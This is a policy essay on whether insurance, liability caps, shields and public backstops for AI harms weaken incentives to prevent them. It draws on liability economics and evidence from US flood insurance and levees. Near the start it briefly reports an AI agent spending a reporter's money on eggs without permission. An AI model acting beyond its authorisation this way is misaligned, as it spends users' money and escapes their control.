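# Does promising compensation for AI harms weaken pressure to prevent them?

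## Who pays for harm and how that affects prevention

Moral hazard occurs when a party has less incentive to avoid harm because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. Economists now use it well beyond insurance contracts, and floods are a common policy example. Critics have long argued that federal flood insurance in the United States and the levees that protect low-lying land encouraged people to build on floodplains.

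The same worry applies to artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that build AI models, and deployers, the businesses that use those models in their products or operations, can harm both people who use a model and people who have never touched it. Some of these harms are tiny. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator, a program that carried out tasks on websites, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Others could be very large. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives a sense of scale by citing the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. Insurers, lawmakers and AI companies have proposed many ways to ensure that someone pays for such losses. Would promising compensation weaken the pressure to prevent the losses?

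### Financial and political pressure

A developer is under financial pressure when an accident would cost it money, whether in damages, higher premiums or lost customers. Political pressure is demand from voters and lawmakers for safety rules, inspections, bans or a right to sue. One kind of pressure can change without the other. If the government promised to cover every loss from AI with taxpayers' money, an accident would cost the developer less, and it would have less financial reason to prevent one. Voters might demand less because victims would be compensated, or they might demand more because their taxes would now pay for the losses, and the economics of liability does not settle which.

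Lawmakers often try to influence developers by changing what they pay for harm. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses those models. They argue this would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced a bill (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025) that would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them as they can over a defective toy. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on a third proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

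*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes a November meeting at which officials from President Trump's AI task force instead recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more. Both camps assume that developers respond to what harm will cost them. A company that fears lawsuits may take more precautions but may also keep quiet about its failures, and the camps disagree about which response matters more.

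### Care, activity and two rules of liability

A firm can reduce the risk it creates in two ways. It can raise its care level, which is how much precaution it takes each time it does something, or lower its activity level, which is how much it does. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell developed this distinction, and his *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) illustrates it with driving. The risk to pedestrians depends on how attentively a motorist drives and how many miles he covers. For an AI developer, care would include testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Activity would include how widely the developer deploys the model and how many tasks it lets the model carry out.

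The two main rules of accident law treat care and activity differently. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the courts, called due care. Negligence is the usual rule (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

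If courts judge accurately and injurers can pay, both strict liability and negligence lead firms to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, a firm weighs the cost of precautions against the harm they avert because it pays for both. Under negligence, it takes due care because that costs less than being held liable, but it then has no reason to take into account the accidents that still happen. Shavell's 1980 article gives the example of a driver who goes out on a whim, drives carefully, and never pays for the small risk he imposes on pedestrians. Similarly, taxi firms that take due care have no liability costs, so competition keeps fares below the true cost of a ride. Passengers then take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt than if fares covered the cost of accidents. The same could happen with AI services.

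Shavell adds in the 2008 entry that the gap extends to anything courts find hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. That seems important for AI, because a court can ask whether a developer ran the customary tests but would struggle to say whether it should have spent three more years inventing better ones.

### The forms a promise can take

Insurance is the most familiar promise of compensation. An insurer collects a premium and pays losses up to a limit, and liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one such policy for US businesses that deploy AI agents. A policyholder's retention is the part of a loss it must pay itself. A risk-based premium falls when the policyholder becomes safer, while a flat premium does not. Abraham, in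 *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, calls the tort system, which handles civil wrongs, ambivalent about liability insurance. The advantage of this insurance is that an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay a judgment in full.

A liability cap is a legal limit on what an injurer must pay. A liability shield is a law that blocks some or all claims against an injurer, often with conditions. Both are promises to the injurer, and they help victims only if lawmakers add another source of payment. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would shield developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

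Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this trade of immunity for openness a carrot and ordinary lawsuits a stick. Haykel's third category, the net, is the no-fault fund, which pays victims without proof that anyone was careless. These funds differ in who finances them and in whether they have recourse, the right of an insurer or fund to recover what it paid a victim from the party responsible.

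For the largest losses, some authors propose a government backstop, in which the state promises to pay losses beyond what firms and insurers cover. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS urges Congress to prepare one for AI catastrophes that would hit many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists backstops among possible tools for such risks, along with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs, and an insurer that developers would own jointly.

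In a vendor indemnity, a developer agrees to pay certain claims against its business customers, which moves the cost from deployer to developer. Contracts can also move costs the other way. CSIS observes that vendors' liability caps leave the remaining risk with deployers, who pass it on to consumers. Income support replaces part of the earnings of people who lose work to AI. Courts do not normally make a company pay for jobs that its product displaces, so income support does not spare the developer a bill, and any pressure it weakens would be political.

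### A model of the decision to prevent harm

Economists usually boil the problem down to a single choice. In the version that Shavell sets out in the 2008 entry, a firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h,

the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly this sum, so it picks the same level of care. It keeps spending as long as one more dollar of precaution cuts the expected harm by more than a dollar.

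Few firms bear the whole cost. Let s be the share of the expected loss that the firm bears. For a single precaution that costs c, the firm goes ahead when

s × (fall in probability) × (harm) > c.

Society gains from the precaution whenever the same inequality holds with s equal to 1. Moral hazard causes harm when a precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the firm that would have to pay for it.

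Suppose an AI failure would cause $10 billion of harm and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. A safety programme costing $60 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would then fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, saving society $100 million a year for $60 million spent. The figures are invented, except for the size of the harm, which roughly matches that of the NotPetya cyberattack. Assume also that the firm is strictly liable and has the assets to pay what it owes, and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

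| Arrangement | Victims receive after the accident | Firm's yearly saving from the programme | Does the firm spend the $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Liability cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | No |
| Full insurance, flat premium | $10 billion | None | No |
| Full insurance, fully risk-based premium | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
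| Taxpayer fund without recourse | $10 billion | None | No |
| Taxpayer fund with 70% recourse | $10 billion | $70 million | Yes |

Under the cap, the programme lowers the firm's chance of paying $2 billion by one percentage point, which is worth $20 million to the firm. With flat insurance, the firm pays a $200 million premium whether or not it runs the programme, and the insurer gets the benefit of any improvement. A fully risk-based premium would drop from $200 million to $100 million once the programme was in place. If a fund recovers 70% of its payments from the firm, the firm bears 70% of the expected loss and so gets 70% of the saving.

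If the firm's liability is capped at K, the programme saves it 1% of K, which exceeds the programme's $60 million cost only when K is above $6 billion, or 60% of the harm. By the same arithmetic, for the programme to be worth funding for the firm, a compensation fund would have to recover more than 60% of its payouts from the firm, and an insurer whose expected claims fell by $100 million would have to pass on more than $60 million of that in lower premiums.

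How much victims receive is a separate choice from how much the injurer's own costs change when it becomes safer or more dangerous. In four of the rows, victims are paid in full and someone other than the firm pays first, yet the firm's saving ranges from nothing to $100 million. Lawmakers could compensate victims fully by adding a public fund that pays the $8 billion above the $2 billion cap, and the firm's saving would still be $20 million. The cap discourages the programme, and the extra payment to victims doesn't weaken the firm's incentive any further. A firm can also pay heavily for its risk without having a financial reason to reduce it, as when a developer pays $200 million a year in flat premiums.

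Shavell also separates compensating victims from deterring carelessness. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims, with administrative costs estimated at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance can compensate them far more cheaply. Shavell therefore concludes that if injurers didn't need an incentive to be careful, it would be best to abolish liability for accidents and let insurance pay the victims.

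### What changes the answer

Under the $2 billion cap, the firm would still pay for any measure that halved the risk for less than $20 million, but not for those that cost between $20 million and $100 million. The cap weakens the incentive more for measures that limit the damage after an accident. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce the loss from $10 billion to $5 billion without making the accident any rarer. At a 2% yearly risk, the system is worth $100 million a year to society but nothing to the firm, which would owe $2 billion in either case.

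The effect of a cap also depends on the liability rule. Suppose the courts apply negligence and treat the $60 million programme as due care. A firm that runs the programme owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the programme saves it the entire expected bill of $200 million, twice the saving under strict liability. The threshold for the cap drops to $3 billion, because 2% of $3 billion is $60 million. A $2 billion cap would still be too low to make the programme worthwhile for the firm. Negligence therefore preserves the incentive to take precautions better than strict liability does when the law limits what firms pay, at least for precautions that a court can identify and check. However, victims of accidents that happen despite due care get nothing from the firm.

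Negligence does less than strict liability to limit how much AI a firm deploys. Suppose a firm already runs a safety programme, its expected harm is still $100 million a year, and doubling its deployment would double that figure. Under full strict liability, the firm expands only if the extra business earns more than $100 million a year after its other costs. If liability is capped at $2 billion, the extra business has to earn more than $20 million a year. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care isn't liable for the harm, so it expands if the extra business earns any profit.

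The share s can also be low before anyone has promised anything. Victims may be unable to show which system injured them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. If the developer expects to pay for only half the harm it causes, s is 0.5 and the firm skips the programme even under full liability. The standard remedy in Shavell's account is to raise damages in proportion, so that a firm with a one-in-two chance of escaping liability pays double when it is caught. The share is also low for judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Any estimate of how a promise changes incentives should therefore start from the share firms would realistically expect to pay without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) centres its analysis of AI insurance on a comparison of this kind, between the care firms take with insurance and the care they take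 without it, given their thin assets, their race for market share and their founders' optimism. Trout has an interest in the answer, as an employee of a company that sells services to the AI insurance market, but the choice of baseline seems right.

A developer might also lose customers, staff and investors' confidence after a serious accident, which gives it a reason to prevent one even when its liability is capped. Under the $2 billion cap, the firm would run the programme after all if the accident would also cost it more than $4 billion in lost business, because its total loss would then exceed $6 billion. Insurers and funds do not normally cover a ruined reputation. For a developer with large revenues, these losses could matter more than the legal rules, although the incentive is weaker when the public cannot tell whose model caused the harm.

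### When insurers can see precautions and when they cannot

Victims receive the same amount in the table's two insurance rows, but the resulting decisions are opposite. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) works out the general case and concludes that allowing the sale of insurance is desirable even though insurance changes the incentive to take care.

Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) reports that many Europeans in the nineteenth century thought it immoral to insure against one's own liability, and that the Soviet Union banned such policies. By 1990, however, insurers were making about 93.5% of all liability payments in the United States.

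In an example from the 2000 article, a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%, which reduces the expected liability by $3,000. If the insurer can observe the precaution, it will cut the price of full cover by $3,000 for a policyholder who takes it. The policyholder then spends the $1,000, which is the right level of care, and nobody carries a risk they would rather not. The insurer can also wait until after an accident to check, if the policy excludes payment when the policyholder skipped an agreed precaution.

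If the insurer can see only that an accident happened, Arnott and Stiglitz explain, it cannot tie its payment to the policyholder's conduct, and the policyholder will normally take less care than society would want. Full cover in Shavell's example would then cost $10,000, because the insurer knows that a fully covered customer has no reason to take the precaution. A policy for $60,000 leaves the customer with $40,000 of the loss. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so it saves the customer an average of $1,200, enough to justify spending $1,000. Since the customer will now be careful, the fair price of the smaller policy is 7% of $60,000, or $4,200, and many customers would choose it over full cover at $10,000. So an insurer that cannot observe care still tends to sell partial cover. This leaves customers with part of the loss and so preserves some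 of their incentive to take care, though usually less than the ideal amount of care.

Shavell argues for allowing liability insurance even if injurers who have it take too little care. He reasons that injurers are better off with it, or they would not buy it, and that victims do not mind because they receive full damages either way. A ban would therefore hurt injurers without helping victims.

That argument depends on strong assumptions. Shavell accepts that money does not fully compensate anyone for a death. He proposes setting damages for death high enough to deter, and concedes that limits on insurance might make sense where courts award too little. His result also concerns a contract that the injurer pays for. Customers accept a large retention, the part of a loss they bear themselves, because the premium for full cover would include the cost of their own carelessness. Someone who receives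 a free or subsidised promise from the state faces no such charge and has no reason to ask for less cover, so Shavell's result gives little reason to think that an unpriced government backstop would preserve the incentive to prevent harm.

The effect of mandatory insurance on prevention depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell finds that firms with few assets, if required to buy full cover, will take optimal care when insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly, provided the firms cannot escape liability in other ways. If insurers cannot observe precautions, the same requirement removes the share of losses that firms would otherwise bear and leaves them with no incentive to take care, at least in a model where a claim this year does not raise next year's premium. AI insurers probably fall between these two cases, and how close they come to the first depends on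 their methods of inspection.

Insurers can measure a developer's activity more easily than its care. Even a premium that ignores precautions can rise with the number of customers the developer serves, and Trout argues that such crude pricing would somewhat slow AI companies that race to deploy. In the example above, doubling deployment without the safety programme would raise the price of full cover from $200 million to $400 million.

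How much insurance restrains deployment and how much moral hazard it creates both depend on the size of the policy. OpenAI can reportedly obtain only about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. Against a $10 billion harm, a flat-premium policy of that size would leave the firm with $9.7 billion of the loss. If the firm had the assets to pay that, the safety programme would still save it $97 million a year. Doubling its deployment would add only $6 million to the premium.

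## Flood insurance and building on floodplains

Shavell's case for allowing insurance assumes that buyers pay the full cost of their cover. The US government has sold flood insurance through the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) since 1968, often for far less than it expected to pay in claims. Economists have tried to determine whether the program led more people to live where floods are likely. This is hard because people also move to floodplains for scenery and jobs, and because levees make the land look safer.

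### The bargain of 1968

According to *The Price of Risk* (Fabian, 2024), most private insurers stopped covering floods after the Mississippi River floods of 1927. A single flood can damage thousands of homes, and the people most likely to need cover tend to be the keenest to buy it. For the next four decades, flood victims relied on federal disaster relief. Hurricane Betsy made that relief very expensive in 1965, and Congress passed the National Flood Insurance Act in 1968.

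Under the Act, people can buy federal flood insurance only if their town or county adopts and enforces building rules for flood-prone land. The main rule is that, in high-hazard areas, the lowest floor of a new or substantially improved building must be at or above the level a 100-year flood would reach (Dehring, Lastrapes and colleagues, 2014, *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?*).

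A 100-year flood is one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The name makes it sound rarer than it is, since the chance of at least one such flood over a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 100-year floodplain is the land such a flood would cover, and owners there must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) and draws the flood maps. An NFIP policy pays up to $250,000 for damage to a house and $100,000 for its contents, so owners of expensive houses keep part of the risk. FEMA cannot refuse to insure a property for being too risky, even after repeated floods. Dehring and colleagues report that repeatedly flooded properties accounted for about 1% of policies but 25% to 30% of claims.

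### What policyholders pay

Congress subsidised premiums for buildings that predated their community's flood map. Owners had often built without knowing the risk, and full premiums would have been very high. In *Three Essays on Moral Hazard and Federal Disaster Financing*, Szmurlo (2020) puts the discounts at 60% to 99%. In 1975, the owner of a subsidised building in a coastal storm-surge zone could pay as little as 25 cents for cover that would have cost $25 at the full rate. Lawmakers expected the subsidy to end as storms destroyed these buildings. In October 2023, about 15% of policies still received it, according to Fabian.

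The unsubsidised premiums did not closely reflect risk either. Before 2021, FEMA based them mainly on flood zone, type of building and amount of cover, plus elevation for policyholders inside the floodplain. The owner of a house with no basement and $200,000 of cover could pay the same in Rhode Island as in Florida, where floods are much more likely. Within a flood zone, a house ten feet from the coast could cost the same to insure as one a hundred feet away.

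Since 1990 FEMA has also run the Community Rating System, which discounts premiums in places that do more than the minimum to manage floods. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation counted more than 1,700 eligible communities in April 2024. Local governments earn points for measures such as raising the ground level and making flood maps public, and more points bring a larger discount. This is a form of risk-based premium, but it rewards a community's efforts rather than a single owner's. Woodwell Climate's *The insurance industry isn't built to keep up with rising floods* points out that FEMA raises premiums across the state to make up for the discounts, so towns that do little help pay for other towns' discounts.

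In October 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, a pricing method that bases each premium on the individual property's flood risk. About two-thirds of premiums rose in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). New policies were charged the full rate immediately. For existing policies, Congress limits increases to 18% a year on main homes and 25% on other properties. If the full rate stays constant, a family that pays 40% of it needs six annual increases of 18% to reach it, and a family that pays 10% needs fourteen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 95% of policies might not reach full rates until 2037.

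### Debt and legal status

In March 2026 the NFIP owed the US Treasury $22.525 billion and could legally borrow another $7.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). Congress had already cancelled $16 billion of debt in 2017, at taxpayers' expense, so that the NFIP could pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. Current and future policyholders are responsible for the remaining debt, and their premiums pay about $619 million a year in interest.

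The NFIP's debt is weak evidence of moral hazard. Congress designed the program to borrow after extreme events, and it borrowed $16.6 billion in fiscal year 2006 alone, after Hurricane Katrina and two other storms. An insurer that charged less than its expected claims would also run up debt, even if its prices had no effect on where people lived.

Congress has not given the NFIP a long-term renewal in years. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, reports 36 short-term extensions since the end of the 2017 fiscal year. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, FEMA could not sell or renew policies. The current extension runs through December 11, 2026, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026), a notice from NAHB, the home builders' trade association.

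### Cover, subsidy and building rules

When a community joins the NFIP, its residents can buy coverage, often for less than the cost of the risk, and anyone who builds there must follow the flood rules. The coverage, the subsidy and the rules affect building differently, but people often attribute all of their effects to "flood insurance".

Suppose a house on a floodplain suffers an average of $3,000 of flood damage a year. A family that might live there dislikes the uncertainty and would treat going uninsured as a cost of $4,500 a year. Raising the house on piles would cost $1,500 a year over the life of the mortgage and cut the average damage to $600 a year. These figures are invented, but FEMA once estimated that premiums for subsidised policies were about 40% of full cost.

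| Arrangement | Yearly cost to the family | Yearly cost to everyone, including the family |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, house not raised | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Insurance at full cost, house not raised | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Insurance at 40% of cost, house not raised | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| Insurance at 40% of cost, rules require raising | $1,740 | $2,100 |

Suppose flood damage to a house on a floodplain averages $3,000 a year. A family that values the location at $4,000 a year would stay away without insurance but move in if it could buy cover at full cost. More people would then live on the floodplain and floods would do more damage, but the benefit to the family would exceed the cost of the damage. A family that values the location at $2,000 a year would move in only if the premium were subsidised, and society would lose $1,000 a year. Growth on the floodplain is therefore not enough to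 show that insurance did harm, because some of it may come from families like the first.

The subsidy also weakens the family's incentive to raise the house. Raising it costs $1,500 but would lower the subsidised premium by only $960. Without the subsidy, the premium would fall by $2,400, so the family would raise the house even if no rule required it. With the subsidy, they would need a rule to make them do it. In the terms used for AI developers, the choice to live on the floodplain concerns activity level, and the choice to raise the house concerns care level.

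### What happened when communities joined

The best-known study of building is *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?* (Browne, Dehring and colleagues, 2019). It used county data on housing starts and building permits in Florida from 1975 to 1989, when almost every community there joined the program. It could therefore compare counties where many towns were already members with counties where few were. The federal mapping schedule largely determined when a town could join, and it seemed to follow flood risk more than the pace of building, so the timing worked something like an experiment.

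In a master's thesis, *The National Flood Insurance Program and Housing Development*, Tomlinson (2021) estimates that after communities joined the program, building rose 37% in non-coastal counties and fell 65% in coastal counties with an average amount of flood-zone land. The estimated rise for the average community was 16%.

If cheap insurance were the main influence, the coast should have seen the largest increase, because the risk was greatest there. Browne and colleagues suspect that the cost of meeting the building rules explains the coastal decline, but David Eckles, one of the four economists, said in Terry College of Business' *Perilous property* that the research did not determine the reasons. The size of the decline is also uncertain. The 2014 draft by Dehring and colleagues, which used data up to 2000, found no significant change on the coast, although the published paper reports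 that extending its data to 1998 made little difference.

The way the NFIP prices new buildings makes the conjecture more plausible. Once a community had its detailed flood map, new houses had to meet the elevation rules and no longer qualified for the explicit subsidy. A builder on the Florida coast therefore bore most of the cost of the rules but benefited less from cheap premiums than the owner of an old house next door.

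A 1998 study by Cordes and Yezer, as described by Dehring and colleagues, fits this account. In the 42 beachfront communities it covered, joining the NFIP's initial "emergency" phase, when new buildings could still get subsidised premiums, increased permits for single-family homes by around 50%. Moving on to the regular phase, which had smaller subsidies, had no further effect.

Other work found little or no effect on building. Tomlinson applied a method like the one used for Florida to 159 counties in Georgia from 1970 to 2019 and found no overall effect. The estimates were weakly negative away from the coast and more strongly negative in coastal counties' 500-year floodplains, which have at least a 0.2% chance of flooding each year. In 1982, the Government Accountability Office looked at coastal communities and found no link between insurance and the rate of development, though it did not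 run a rigorous statistical test. Of the 115 knowledgeable people it surveyed, 98 believed that flood insurance encouraged development.

### People who stayed

Building permits don't show how many people stay in existing houses. *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?* (Peralta and Scott, 2024) uses tax records that show how many people stayed in each US county, and how many arrived, each year from 1990 to 2011.

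The NFIP gave thousands of communities rough flood maps in the 1970s. FEMA, created in 1979, replaced them with detailed maps over the following decades, in an order that depended little on flood risk. A community that received a detailed map had a year to join the NFIP before it risked losing access to federal disaster aid, and about 95% of the communities FEMA targeted joined. Peralta and Scott compared the changes in counties after the detailed maps arrived with the changes in counties still waiting for them.

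County populations ended up about 5% larger than they would otherwise have been, mostly because some residents stayed who would have moved away. The number of residents who stayed rose by about 5.6%. The number of newcomers rose by an estimated 3%, but this figure is less certain. Newcomers alone could have accounted for the whole increase only if their number had risen by about 71%.

The effect on population also grew with flood risk. Each additional flood per year in a county's record was associated with a further 3.6% increase in population, or about 5% for a one-standard-deviation increase in risk. At zero flood risk, the effect was not statistically significant. Peralta and Scott calculate that the NFIP increased the population exposed to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans by 6.6% and to Hurricane Harvey in Houston by 14%. Both figures apply an average relationship to individual cities,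 so they are rougher than the main result.

The findings are compatible with falling construction on the Florida coast because they concern different people. The elevation rules apply to new and heavily renovated buildings. People who stay in old houses do not have to raise them and are the most likely to have subsidised premiums. The same program could therefore discourage new building on the coast and keep people in older houses that flood.

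The tax data cover whole counties, so they cannot show whether the extra residents lived on the floodplain or on a hill nearby, and they do not count second homes. The comparison is also between subsidised insurance and almost no insurance, so it cannot separate the effect of being insured from the effect of paying too little for the insurance, as Peralta and Scott acknowledge.

### An extra year of subsidy

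Szmurlo gets closer to measuring the effect of the subsidy. In late 1973 Congress put heavy pressure on flood-prone communities to join the NFIP, and more than 20,000 of them needed detailed maps. While a community waited for its map, any new building could qualify for a subsidised policy and keep it afterwards. Waits ranged from less than a year to more than a decade, so landowners in some communities had much longer than others to build and still get the subsidy.

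Szmurlo measured the result by combining satellite images of land cover from five dates between 1973 and 2000 with historical flood maps. Because the wait might have depended on local politics or on how attractive the waterfront was, Szmurlo used the number of communities that happened to join at about the same time. A town that joined in a busy month was likely to wait longer for reasons unrelated to the town.

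In the Mississippi and Ohio river regions, an extra year of subsidy raised the chance that floodplain land was developed by less than half a percentage point by 1980 and by about two percentage points by 2000. The effect kept growing long after new buildings had stopped qualifying. Szmurlo suggests that the first subsidised houses attracted later ones, as new subdivisions were built around existing settlements. On the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, the effect was 0.6 percentage points in 1980 and 4.5 in 2000, but much of that land would probably have been built on anyway, and the subsidy seems to have made some of the building happen sooner. The simpler coastal estimates, which did not correct for the reasons behind the wait, were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

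Szmurlo estimates that in the Mississippi basin, one extra year of eligibility in the 1970s added about $250 million a year to expected flood costs by 2000. The detailed map also supplied the flood heights that elevation rules depend on, so a longer wait for the map probably meant looser building standards as well as cheaper premiums. The estimate may therefore include some of the effect of those looser standards.

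Cheap insurance could have a similarly lasting effect on AI use. If a government offered it to early deployers and withdrew it a few years later, businesses that had reorganised their work around a risky system might keep using that system.

### A change in price alone

Risk Rating 2.0 changed flood insurance premiums but not who could buy insurance or what they could build. Fabian used the reform to study new development in Florida and North Carolina from 2016 to 2023. For every plot of land in both states, Fabian calculated what a policy would have cost under the old and new methods, then compared building in areas where the premium changed substantially with building where it did not.

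The share of new development fell by 27% in North Carolina and 10% in Florida, relative to comparison areas. These averages include places where premiums rose and places where they fell. Where premiums rose, development dropped by 36% in North Carolina and 14% in Florida. Where premiums fell, it increased by 13% in Florida and did not change in North Carolina. A 10% rise in the premium reduced development by 3.2% in North Carolina and 1.1% in Florida.

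Fabian attributes only part of this to moral hazard. In North Carolina the decline came mostly from outside the official floodplain, in places with little experience of hurricanes and few flood policies. Buyers there may not have known about the risk until they saw the premium. In Florida the decline came mainly from the floodplain and from areas with many second homes. Buyers there probably knew about the risk and had accepted it because the insurance was cheap. The Florida figure is therefore better evidence of moral hazard, even though it is smaller. The North Carolina figure may mostly reflect buyers learning about the risk from the premium. A deployer that knows little about how often an AI system fails could likewise learn something from an insurance quote.

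The study covers two states and only about two years after the reform, but it isolates the effect of price, which the studies of communities joining the NFIP could not do.

### What building rules achieved

Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, studied floodplain building rules in Florida. They compared houses on either side of the boundary of the regulated area and looked at what changed when the rules took effect. The rules reduced new construction in high-risk areas and increased the share of new houses that builders raised off the ground. Using a model of where people choose to live, they estimate that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%.

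Under Florida's rules, about three-quarters of that reduction, or about 45 of the 60 percentage points, came from greater care, as people raised the many houses that stayed on the floodplain. The other quarter, or about 15 points, came from lower activity, as people built in safer places.

The rules were also badly targeted. In many areas they made people raise houses or move when the risk did not justify the expense, yet they still allowed too much building in the most dangerous places. Ostriker and Russo find that the rules achieved at most about a tenth of the possible welfare gain. A tax that rose with flood risk would do much better, gaining more than $2,700 for each newly developed house. A rule that applied the same safety requirements to every AI model above a certain size would probably have a similar weakness, since models of the same size can pose very different risks.

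### Which effect the evidence blames

The evidence most clearly suggests that underpriced insurance encourages building on floodplains. In Florida, building fell where premiums rose and increased where premiums fell, while access to insurance and the rules stayed the same. Floodplain development was also greater where subsidies for new buildings lasted longer. The larger population in flood-prone counties is consistent with an effect of underpricing, though it could partly result from insurance being available at all.

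None of these studies measures what happens when people who had no flood insurance can buy it at full cost. Economic theory suggests that some of them would move to riskier places. Peralta and Scott call this a perverse incentive even at a fair price, but they also note that households pay for the risk they accept when the premium is fair. If they pay for that risk, it is hard to see why the extra building would be a problem.

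The building rules reduced damage, and they may be why construction fell on the Florida coast. Communities adopt them to get insurance, so abolishing the NFIP could remove the rules along with the subsidy. A council that President Trump set up to review FEMA recommended in May 2026 that private insurers take over some NFIP policies. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could make the rules harder to enforce, because a town would have less to lose by ignoring them. It could also leave the NFIP with the riskiest houses, since private insurers would not want policies priced below their cost.

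The effect of underpricing also looks moderate. A 10% increase in premiums reduced new development in Florida by only about 1%. FEMA estimates that about 4% of US homeowners have flood insurance, although the share is much higher among those with mortgages on floodplain homes. Subsidised insurance probably increased the number of people living in dangerous places, but the studies do not support the claim that it explains most floodplain building.

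A flood insurance subsidy can be worth its cost even if it causes some moral hazard. In *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, Gruber and Solomon (2026) weigh the extra risk-taking against two benefits. Insured families draw less on other public budgets, and a subsidy protects owners from sudden premium increases when new climate projections show that their homes are riskier than anyone thought. They conclude that the best subsidy is 52%, about the level before the 2021 reform.

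Higher prices also leave some people without insurance. Ortega and Petkov (2024), in *To Improve Is to Change?*, found that Risk Rating 2.0 led more policyholders to leave the NFIP and fewer to join. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025) describes research that found an especially large drop in enrollment in lower-income communities. A family that gives up its policy but stays in its house faces the same flood risk with less money to recover, so accurate prices can improve prevention and still leave victims worse off.

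The flood record suggests that the price of an AI backstop deserves more attention than the promise to pay. If Congress covered catastrophic AI losses and charged developers nothing, or charged them all the same fee, the backstop would resemble the NFIP at its most heavily subsidised. Safety conditions could offset some of the harm, as elevation rules did. Relying on raising the price later would be risky, because the NFIP's subsidy for older buildings was also supposed to be temporary, and some owners may still be paying less than the full rate in 2037.

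An uninsured homeowner bears most of the cost of flood damage, apart from any disaster aid, and so has a strong reason to avoid it. The harm from an AI developer's failures, however, can fall mainly on other people. Cheap flood insurance took away an incentive that homeowners already had, but a developer that couldn't pay a court judgment may have little incentive to lose. A business that deploys an AI system and insures its own losses is more like the floodplain homeowner, because it would otherwise bear those losses itself.

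## Levees and the development behind them

A levee is an embankment, usually of earth, that keeps water off low-lying land. Unlike flood insurance, which changes who pays for a flood, a levee reduces how often the land floods. Engineers design it to hold back floods up to a certain size, so it stops the small, frequent ones, but a larger flood can still pour over the top or break through.

The levee effect is the growth in building behind flood defences, which raises the loss when the defences fail. Moral hazard explains only part of it. An uninsured family would bear most of its own loss, but may still move behind a levee because the land is safer or because it wrongly believes the danger has gone. Moral hazard arises when other people pay for the protection, as when taxpayers fund the levee and residents expect them to strengthen it later.

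### From Gilbert White to the safe development paradox

The geographer Gilbert White did the most to spread the idea in the United States. *Interview with Gilbert F. White*, an oral history, notes that White was questioning how effective levees and dams were before he finished his 1942 dissertation on how people adjust to floods. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

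In the late 1950s, White led a team that studied building on urban floodplains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the team found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising despite the $4 billion spent on flood protection since 1936. Developers often started building before work on the defences had begun. White's team concluded that the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal levees, had unwittingly become one of the country's major real estate developers.

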